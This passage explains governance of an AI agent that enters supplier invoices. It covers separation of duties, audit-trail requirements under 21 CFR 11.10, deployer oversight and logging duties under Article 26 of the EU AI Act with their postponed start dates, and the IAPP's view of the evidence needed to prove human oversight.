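An agent can't be disciplined or sued, so a person or the company has to answer for each entry it makes. *Separation of duties*, a principle of financial control, splits a transaction among people so that no one can both make an improper payment and hide it. In the example, the agent enters invoices, a clerk reviews exceptions, someone else releases payments, and only a fourth person can change bank details. The person who writes the agent's instructions shouldn't approve its entries. A second agent with its own login doesn't add much separation if it runs on the same model, because it may misread the same invoices.

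The US regulation *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR, 21 CFR 11.10) shows what a good audit trail contains. It requires drug makers and other companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration to keep secure, computer-generated and time-stamped records of every action that creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change must not obscure the record's earlier contents, and companies must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself. They must also check that only authorised people can alter or sign records, and have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures. If an agent used a clerk's signature, the clerk would be answerable for entries they had never seen.

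The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system, if the law classes the system as high-risk. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. It must also keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

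An agent that only enters supplier invoices is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the areas the law covers, so an agent that updates credit assessments or staff records is more likely to qualify. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly after it, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

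The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, says that proving oversight takes more than an organisation chart. As evidence, it lists a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The invoice company's queues would produce most of this during normal work if the system saved each decision with the clerk's name and the values on the screen at the time.
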